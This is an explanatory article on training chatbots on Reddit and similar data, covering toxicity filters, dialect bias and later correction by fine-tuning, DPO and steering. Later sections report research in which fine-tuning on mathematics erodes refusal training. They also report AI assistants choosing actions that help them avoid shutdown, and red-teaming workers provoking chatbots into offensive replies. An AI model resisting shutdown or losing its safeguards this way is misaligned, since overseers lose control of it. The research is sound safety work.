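DialoGPT's blocklist applied only to replies, so it would have kept the stranger's sympathetic reply. But it would also have kept a polite "I agree" in answer to a racist comment, and DialoGPT's tendency to agree shows the risk of training on such replies. Filtering on the context as well removes both kinds of reply. A classifier that evaluated each reply together with its context could in principle keep the sympathy and remove the agreement, but it would need training examples in which people had labeled the difference.

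A model trained without abusive text may also respond badly to abusive users. Xu, Ju and colleagues point out that their models often copied the user's words, so a model trained without insults might repeat them. This is one reason some developers keep toxic text on purpose.

### Other methods in the same study

Xu, Ju and colleagues also tried methods that don't remove conversations. In one, they kept the flagged examples but replaced the recorded replies with an offer to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding. In another, a second program checked both sides of each live conversation and changed the subject if it detected a problem. They also tried preventing the model from writing words on a list.

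The next table compares these methods on BlenderBot, which has 2.7 billion parameters. The first column of results uses ordinary Reddit conversations. The second uses 180 conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke a chatbot, with three people judging whether each reply was acceptable.

| Method | Replies flagged by classifier | Acceptable replies to provocation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 55.0% |
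| Banning listed words from replies | 7.9% or 9.1%, depending on the list | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on changes of subject | 0.9% | 75.6% |
| Checking messages during the chat | not measured | 94.4% |

Banning words achieved little, because the model could still be offensive without them. The program that checked messages did best under provocation, partly because the researchers had trained it on other conversations in which workers tried to provoke chatbots. They did not test the two models trained on filtered Reddit text under provocation, and those models were also smaller than BlenderBot. The results therefore don't show whether filtering would have made a chatbot harder to provoke.

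Changing the subject can itself seem callous. The fine-tuned model changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies to the Reddit conversations, but almost never in ordinary friendly ones. In one training example, someone writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" The original reply was "I accept that I hate you too", and the replacement proposes talking about a chain of party shops. The replacement is inoffensive, but a lonely person might find it as callous as the insult.

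### Dialects wrongly flagged

Filters make mistakes about some people more often than about others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied African American English, a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. They trained one classifier on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had labelled and another on a second collection of about 100,000 tweets. A program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The table shows how often the classifiers flagged harmless tweets.

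| Dialect | Wrongly called offensive (first classifier) | Wrongly called abusive (second classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| White-aligned English | 9.0% | 4.5% |

Perspective API had a similar problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

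If a tenth of the harmless tweets in a corpus are in African American English, the first classifier would keep 53.7% of those and 91.0% of the rest, reducing the dialect's share from 10% to about 6%. Its error rates are probably lower on tweets that weren't selected for containing hateful terms. Still, when Sap and colleagues ran both classifiers on a general collection of 56 million tweets, tweets in African American English were more than twice as likely to be flagged.

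Some of the bias comes from the people who label the training examples. In an experiment, workers said that 42.5% of a sample of tweets in African American English could offend someone, while other workers, who were told the tweets' dialect, said this of only 33.1%. A developer who commissions labels can therefore easily reduce the bias by telling workers the dialect, but most developers use classifiers that someone else has trained.

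In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods of making GPT-2 less toxic. The closest to filtering a corpus was fine-tuning the model on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. The methods that changed the model's predictions made it worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially tweets in African American English and those that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

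One method, which steers the model away from toxic text during generation, roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English but more than quadrupled it on tweets mentioning minorities. Fine-tuning seems to have done less damage, as it was the only one of the four methods whose output workers did not rate as less fluent than the original model's. But when the prompts were in African American English, all four methods made the model more likely to change the topic.

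A filter meant to make a chatbot kinder can make it more callous, as well as less fair, toward speakers of African American English if it removes much of that dialect from the training data. If someone writes in the dialect that their brother has died, and the chatbot changes the subject because it learned little of it, the person will feel ignored.

### Effects on general ability

Filtering can also make a model less capable. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed pages from a large web collection if Perspective API scored them above a chosen limit, then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions on subjects such as biology and common sense. The last column compares these models' scores with those of a model trained on all the pages.

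| Pages removed | Text left | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Models trained with the strictest filter were the least likely to produce toxic text but also the worst at recognising it. Removing 24% of the pages for toxicity lowered question-answering scores by 2.0%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect the smaller amount of text, but that is less likely because removing 27% of the pages for low quality raised scores by 1.2%. The toxic pages must have contained something useful, perhaps because long and well-written documents often include some strong language.

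Even so, a loss of 1 or 2% in answering questions is small for a chatbot meant mainly to respond to people's feelings, so a developer could still use a moderate filter.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that professional writing is cleaner. In the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, the books were much more profane, toxic and sexual than average. Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile with one category of text removed at a time. Removing books reduced their measure of toxic output by 6.2%, while removing social text increased it by 0.4%. The comparison is uneven because books made up about 7% of the collection and social text only about 1%, and books contain narration as well as dialogue. But anyone who would filter Reddit for offensive language should probably filter professionally written fiction too.

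### Reddit in recent open corpora

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does, so outsiders can see how its use of Reddit has changed. Its corpus *Dolma* (2024) contained about three trillion tokens. According to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), Reddit supplied 2.9% of the tokens in one version, or nearly 90 billion.

*Dolma* cleans its web text with two fast classifiers trained on labelled comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise explicit material. Its developers compared a very strict cut-off, which removed even slightly toxic text, with a looser one that preserved the size of the corpus. They planned to start later versions with more web pages so that they could filter more strictly. Neither classifier was designed to find callous replies.

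Reddit is no longer a separate source in the first stage of training for OLMo 2, a later model from the same institute. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the seven sources as web pages, academic papers, another set of scientific papers, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, encyclopedic text, and general computer code. The web pages are those that a classifier ranked in the top 10% for quality, and some may still contain forum discussions.

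The institute's next model used Reddit differently. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a first training stage with 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic documents, code and other text, and a second with 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material. About 5.9% of the second stage consists of questions and answers generated from Reddit posts. This rewriting probably preserves much of what Reddit users know while discarding how they talk to each other. It removes rude replies without a blocklist, but a developer who wants a chatbot to learn conversation from people also loses the kind replies.

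## Correcting the model after training on mixed data

A developer can also leave rude replies in the training data and train the model afterwards to be polite. The model then keeps the fluency and the kind replies that it learned from social media. People still have to make difficult judgements about which replies are acceptable, but only for a much smaller set of examples, which they can read one by one.

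### How later training changes the replies

Correction usually starts with fine-tuning on chosen replies. The developer collects conversations in which one side answers as the chatbot should, then continues training the model on them. Roller, Dinan and colleagues built Facebook's BlenderBot this way (*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, 2020). The model learned to predict the recorded reply during both the initial training and the fine-tuning.

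Suppose a model trained on a forum answers "I failed my driving test" with "who cares" 20% of the time and "oh no" 10% of the time. The developer then fine-tunes it on conversations in which people always sympathise. "Oh no" becomes more likely, which makes "who cares" less likely. But the model learns only from the replies in the new conversations, so training never marks "who cares" as a bad answer, and the model may still say it in situations those conversations don't cover.

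Preference training marks bad answers explicitly. Someone compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one. In a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm then makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes against the model as it was before this stage:

margin = log[new p(preferred) / old p(preferred)] − log[new p(rejected) / old p(rejected)]

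Training then reduces an error that shrinks as the margin grows:

error = −log[1 / (1 + e^(−β × margin))]

The number β controls how far the new model may differ from the old one. If the probability of "oh no" rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and that of "who cares" falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the margin is log 2 − log 0.25, or log 8. With β set to 1, the error falls from 0.69 to 0.12.

An older method uses people's comparisons of replies to train a second program that scores them. The chatbot then writes new replies, and an algorithm reinforces those with high scores. In *constitutional AI*, a language model compares the replies using a written list of principles, so people don't have to judge every pair. One principle could be to prefer the reply that takes the other person's feelings more seriously. The language model also takes the user's message into account, so it can prefer "It was only a dog" when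 the user feared a burglar but reject it when the user's dog has died.

Correction changes which replies a model tends to give, but the model can keep the ability to give the others. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, a shorter version of their study of Reddit filters, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Reddit-trained model on conversations with style labels so that they could choose the style of its replies. Workers who tried to provoke the model judged 34.0% of its replies offensive when the label was "calm" and 89.5% when it was "hostile". Each figure comes from only about 200 replies, and some workers were better at provoking chatbots than others, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

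### What fine-tuning did for BlenderBot

BlenderBot's first training corpus contained 1.5 billion Reddit comments. Roller and colleagues filtered out several kinds of comments, including those that were deleted, contained web links or came from known bots, but had no rule against offensive language. They then fine-tuned the model on four sets of conversations between paid workers, who were told not to use toxic language.

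| Conversations | Utterances | What the workers did |
|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 140,000 | Got to know each other while playing assigned characters |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 50,000 | Described emotional situations and responded to them |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 194,000 | Discussed a topic with the help of an encyclopedia |
| Blended Skill Talk | 76,000 | Combined the other three tasks |

The four sets contain 460,000 utterances, or one for about every 3,300 Reddit comments. (The 5,000 polite conversations that Baheti and colleagues mention are presumably the last set alone.)

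To measure the effect on toxicity, Roller and colleagues had a small version of the model, with 90 million parameters, reply to conversations from Reddit and ConvAI2, and they checked the replies with a word list and a toxicity classifier.

| Replies from | Reddit: listed word | Reddit: flagged by classifier | ConvAI2: flagged by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.9% | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Model trained only on Reddit | 4.4% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
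| Same model after fine-tuning | 0.6% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

In the friendly ConvAI2 conversations, the classifier flagged the Reddit model about three times as often as it flagged the workers. The model was evidently still using Reddit's style of conversation in small talk. After fine-tuning, its rate was lower than the workers' rate.

The improvement was smaller in Reddit conversations. Fine-tuning removed 86% of the replies with listed words but only 47% of those the classifier flagged, so swearing seems easier to train away than abuse in ordinary words.

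The 2.7-billion-parameter version improved in a similar way, from 8.1% to 1.8% on ConvAI2. When people compared the fine-tuned model's conversations with those of the Reddit-only model, 61% preferred to talk to the fine-tuned model. Some of this preference may come from the greater empathy that Rashkin and colleagues found after fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues, but Roller and colleagues did not count callous replies.

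The benefit disappeared when users were hostile. Xu, Ju and colleagues also tested the large Reddit-only model on their 180 provocative conversations, and people judged 57.2% of its replies acceptable, compared with 55.0% of BlenderBot's. The difference is four replies, so fine-tuning made the model neither better nor worse at handling provocation.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports a similar pattern in general language models. Further training on chosen text made them less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but they could still continue a prompt with something toxic.

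### The case for showing models hostility

Xu, Ju and colleagues argue that removing toxic text from the training data can't be enough, because users will supply their own. They cite a study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person. Other research they cite suggests that users are abusive without provocation in about one in ten chatbot conversations. A model trained only on polite conversation would have no examples of how to reply to such users, and might copy them or agree with them.

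The researchers had workers try to get chatbots to say something offensive in 5,784 conversations. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of the workers' offensive messages, compared with 12.9% of their inoffensive ones. In one test conversation, a person says they go to the park to steal things when nobody is looking. BlenderBot answers, "That sounds like a lot of fun. Do you have any pets?"

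This example supports only part of the argument. BlenderBot's Reddit training data must have contained a vast number of insults, and the model still approved of the thefts. This exposure had not taught it to respond well to hostility, because people on Reddit often answer hostility with agreement or more hostility. The model lacked examples of good answers, and a developer can write those whether or not the original corpus contains abuse.

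Another test gives some reason to doubt that filtering leaves a model unable to handle abuse. Xu, Ju and colleagues had chatbots reply to toxic comments from Wikipedia. Among the models without extra protection, DialoGPT did best, with 68.3% of its replies acceptable, and GPT-2 did worst, with 54.4%. DialoGPT's developers had filtered their data for offensive language, while GPT-2's had apparently filtered theirs only for quality. The models differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that filtering made DialoGPT worse at dealing with abuse.

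The researchers also compared filtering with their own remedy, teaching the model to change the subject. They fine-tuned all the models, each with 400 million parameters, on BlenderBot's four sets of polite conversations. They then used the classifier to check the models' replies to Reddit conversations.

| Pre-training on Reddit | Extra examples during fine-tuning | Flagged replies |
|---|---|---|
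| Flagged messages removed | None | 6.8% |
| Replies replaced with changes of subject | None | 13.2% |
| Replies replaced with changes of subject | Changes of subject | 6.1% |
| Replies replaced with changes of subject | Changes of subject, with three times the weight | 0.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model that had learned to change the subject did so far too often, but only 0.05% of its replies were flagged. Fine-tuning on polite conversations fixed this but also removed much of the model's protection, raising the flagged rate to 13.2%. A short later stage of training can therefore undo good behavior as well as bad. The method worked best when the developers kept teaching the desired response during fine-tuning.

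An apology with some emotion may be a better response to abuse to teach the model than a change of subject. Xu, Ju and colleagues cite experiments in which people enjoyed talking to a chatbot more when it responded this way than when it avoided the remark or retaliated. A developer worried about callousness could write such replies, especially for users who are rude because they are upset.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

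Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, adding toxic text to the training data to see whether it makes a model easier to correct. (This is a different Li from those mentioned earlier.) They trained models of about a billion parameters on C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models on each mixture to reduce the influence of chance.

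Their reasoning concerns how a model represents ideas. Researchers can often describe a concept as a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues call the largest overlap a concept's entanglement:

entanglement of concept i = largest value of |v_i · v_j| among all other concepts j

Here, v_i and v_j are directions of length one. A value of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with talk about illness, pushing the model one step away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 of a step along the illness direction, which could spoil its replies to a sick user.

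In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They expected the same to happen with toxicity in a language model. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the internal activity of two of their larger models. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained on 25% 4chan data than for the one trained on none, and more of them were highly accurate.

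The researchers then corrected the models by fine-tuning, DPO or steering. Steering leaves the trained model unchanged but shifts its internal activity away from toxicity during text generation. Perspective API scored the models' responses to prompts from ToxiGen, which concern minority groups, and to prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores are better.

| Correction | ToxiGen: no 4chan | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
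|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text, but after each correction it was the less toxic of the two. The advantage was small with fine-tuning and large with DPO. With steering, the best share of 4chan data was about 10%. Larger shares gave worse results, though still better than with no 4chan data.

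The steering results look better than they are, because strong steering also damages the model's general ability to predict text. Under strong steering, the reported losses correspond to a perplexity on ordinary web text of about 25 for the 4chan model and 18 for the clean one. With medium steering, the 4chan model's perplexity was about 17, close to that of the strongly steered clean model. It still did much better than that model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on *RealToxicityPrompts* (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO results are more convincing, because both models had a perplexity of about 15 after correction.

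These findings don't mean that chatbot developers should seek out 4chan posts. Li, Chen and colleagues started with unusually clean text, whereas a corpus that includes Reddit already contains plenty of abuse. For developers who use Reddit, the study is mainly an argument against very strict filtering when preference training will follow. Its toxicity scores are also of little use for judging replies that are polite but cold.

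### How long a correction lasts

Other researchers think developers should deal with harmful text much earlier. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write that "alignment is not unlearning". They argue that later training may hide what a model learned from harmful text, and that further training on something as harmless as mathematics can bring it back.

They tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. After pre-training, they fine-tuned the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and all of them seemed safe. Then they trained the models further on GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics problems that contains nothing to encourage compliance with harmful requests. Afterwards, the model pre-trained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, nearly four times its earlier rate.

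Maini and colleagues repeated the test with different pre-training text. They rated each document's safety from 0 (safe) to 5 and added one kind of material at a time.

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusing | 25.1% |
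| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

The rewritten text keeps the facts and explains why something is harmful. For example, a caption about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. As further protection, the researchers inserted a special warning marker into unsafe text during pre-training. When the model later wrote a reply, a program compared several unfinished versions and discarded the half that were most likely to lead to the marker, according to the model's predictions. This lowered the rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only during fine-tuning.

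These results are a serious objection to relying on correction alone, but they don't support strict filtering either. Training on only the safest text made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen unsafe material and so hadn't learned to handle it, which is roughly what Xu, Ju and colleagues would predict. The safest text may also have been less varied, which could have weakened the model in other ways.

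The test measures compliance with requests for things like malware or fraud, so it is only indirect evidence about rudeness. A model could refuse all such requests and still be callous to someone whose dog had died. But if training on a few mathematics problems can weaken a model's refusals, it might weaken its politeness too.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked more directly whether the effects of pre-training survive correction. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model then answered thousands of questions as an AI assistant, choosing between a responsible action and one that would, for example, help it avoid being shut down.

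The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose training text included about 1% invented documents in which AI systems behave well. The pre-training text still affected behavior after both models went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the other 9%.

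A model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose badly 51% of the time before correction, more often than the ordinary model, but did better than the ordinary model after correction. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target later, which fits the 4chan results.

The experiment's invented documents included science-fiction passages and film plot summaries, along with news articles and research papers. The researchers trained another model on text with most discussion of AI removed, including villains such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That model made bad choices 31% of the time before correction. Because the filter also removed so much else, this result doesn't isolate the effect of film villains. It does give developers a reason to consider what the characters in a film corpus do as well as how they speak.

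### Current assistants and smaller projects

The correction stage for a current assistant is much larger than BlenderBot's. Tice and colleagues based their correction stage on the published recipe for Olmo 3. They fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them about safety, then trained on 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, 26,000 of them about safety. The safety examples deal largely with dangerous requests and toxic language. Tice and colleagues add that leading laboratories now commonly use additional methods, including constitutional AI and training models to reason about written safety rules.

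Any one conversation corpus is small compared with the text these assistants train on first. Even the latest OpenSubtitles collection, in all its languages, would add less than 1% to the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's first stage. Replacing Reddit threads with film dialogue in that stage would probably change an assistant's manners less than the choice of preferred replies would. A small share of the data can still matter if it is about the behaviour in question, as the invented documents about AI were, but most film dialogue has nothing to do with how a chatbot should treat its users.

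The choice of corpus matters more when a developer can do little to correct the model afterwards, as is often the case with small models. In the 4chan study, fine-tuning the billion-parameter model trained on clean text lowered its ToxiGen score by only about two points, and DPO lowered it by less than three. The fine-tuning data was general-purpose, so better-chosen examples might have lowered the score further. But a developer who trains a small model mostly on conversations, without a large collection of preferred replies, has to expect its replies to be much like those in the corpus.

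Languages with few resources present a similar problem. Roller and colleagues used only English data, and Tice and colleagues trained their models in English. Xu, Ju and colleagues relied on English-speaking workers in the United States and warn that this will not be enough for other languages and cultures, where people may find different things offensive. Subtitles exist in many languages for which nobody has published a large set of preferred replies. Some of what a multilingual model learns from English corrections may carry over to these languages, but a developer would need speakers of each one to check whether the model's replies are kind.

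The corpus may matter most for a specialised companion chatbot, which offers friendship or emotional support. Its developer will probably fine-tune a finished assistant on conversations in the desired style, so training on the corpus comes after the correction and can undo it. Xing and colleagues likewise trained models on tweets after the models had learned to follow instructions. They later tried to repair one model with up to 50,000 general instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets. Its score for the risk of following harmful instructions remained 17.4 points worse than the original model's. Examples aimed at safety might have worked better, but the researchers didn't test any.

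The timing results of Tice and colleagues support the same conclusion. Before correction, text about AI had a larger effect when they added it near the end of pre-training. After correction, a model that received the positive documents only in the last 1% of pre-training chose badly 15.2% of the time, almost as good as the 13.2% for a model trained on ten times as many throughout pre-training.

A developer who fine-tunes an assistant on film scripts or Reddit threads should therefore test again whether it is polite to upset and hostile users as well as friendly ones. Mixing examples of good replies into the fine-tuning data is a sensible precaution, since Xu, Ju and colleagues kept their model's protection from weakening this way.
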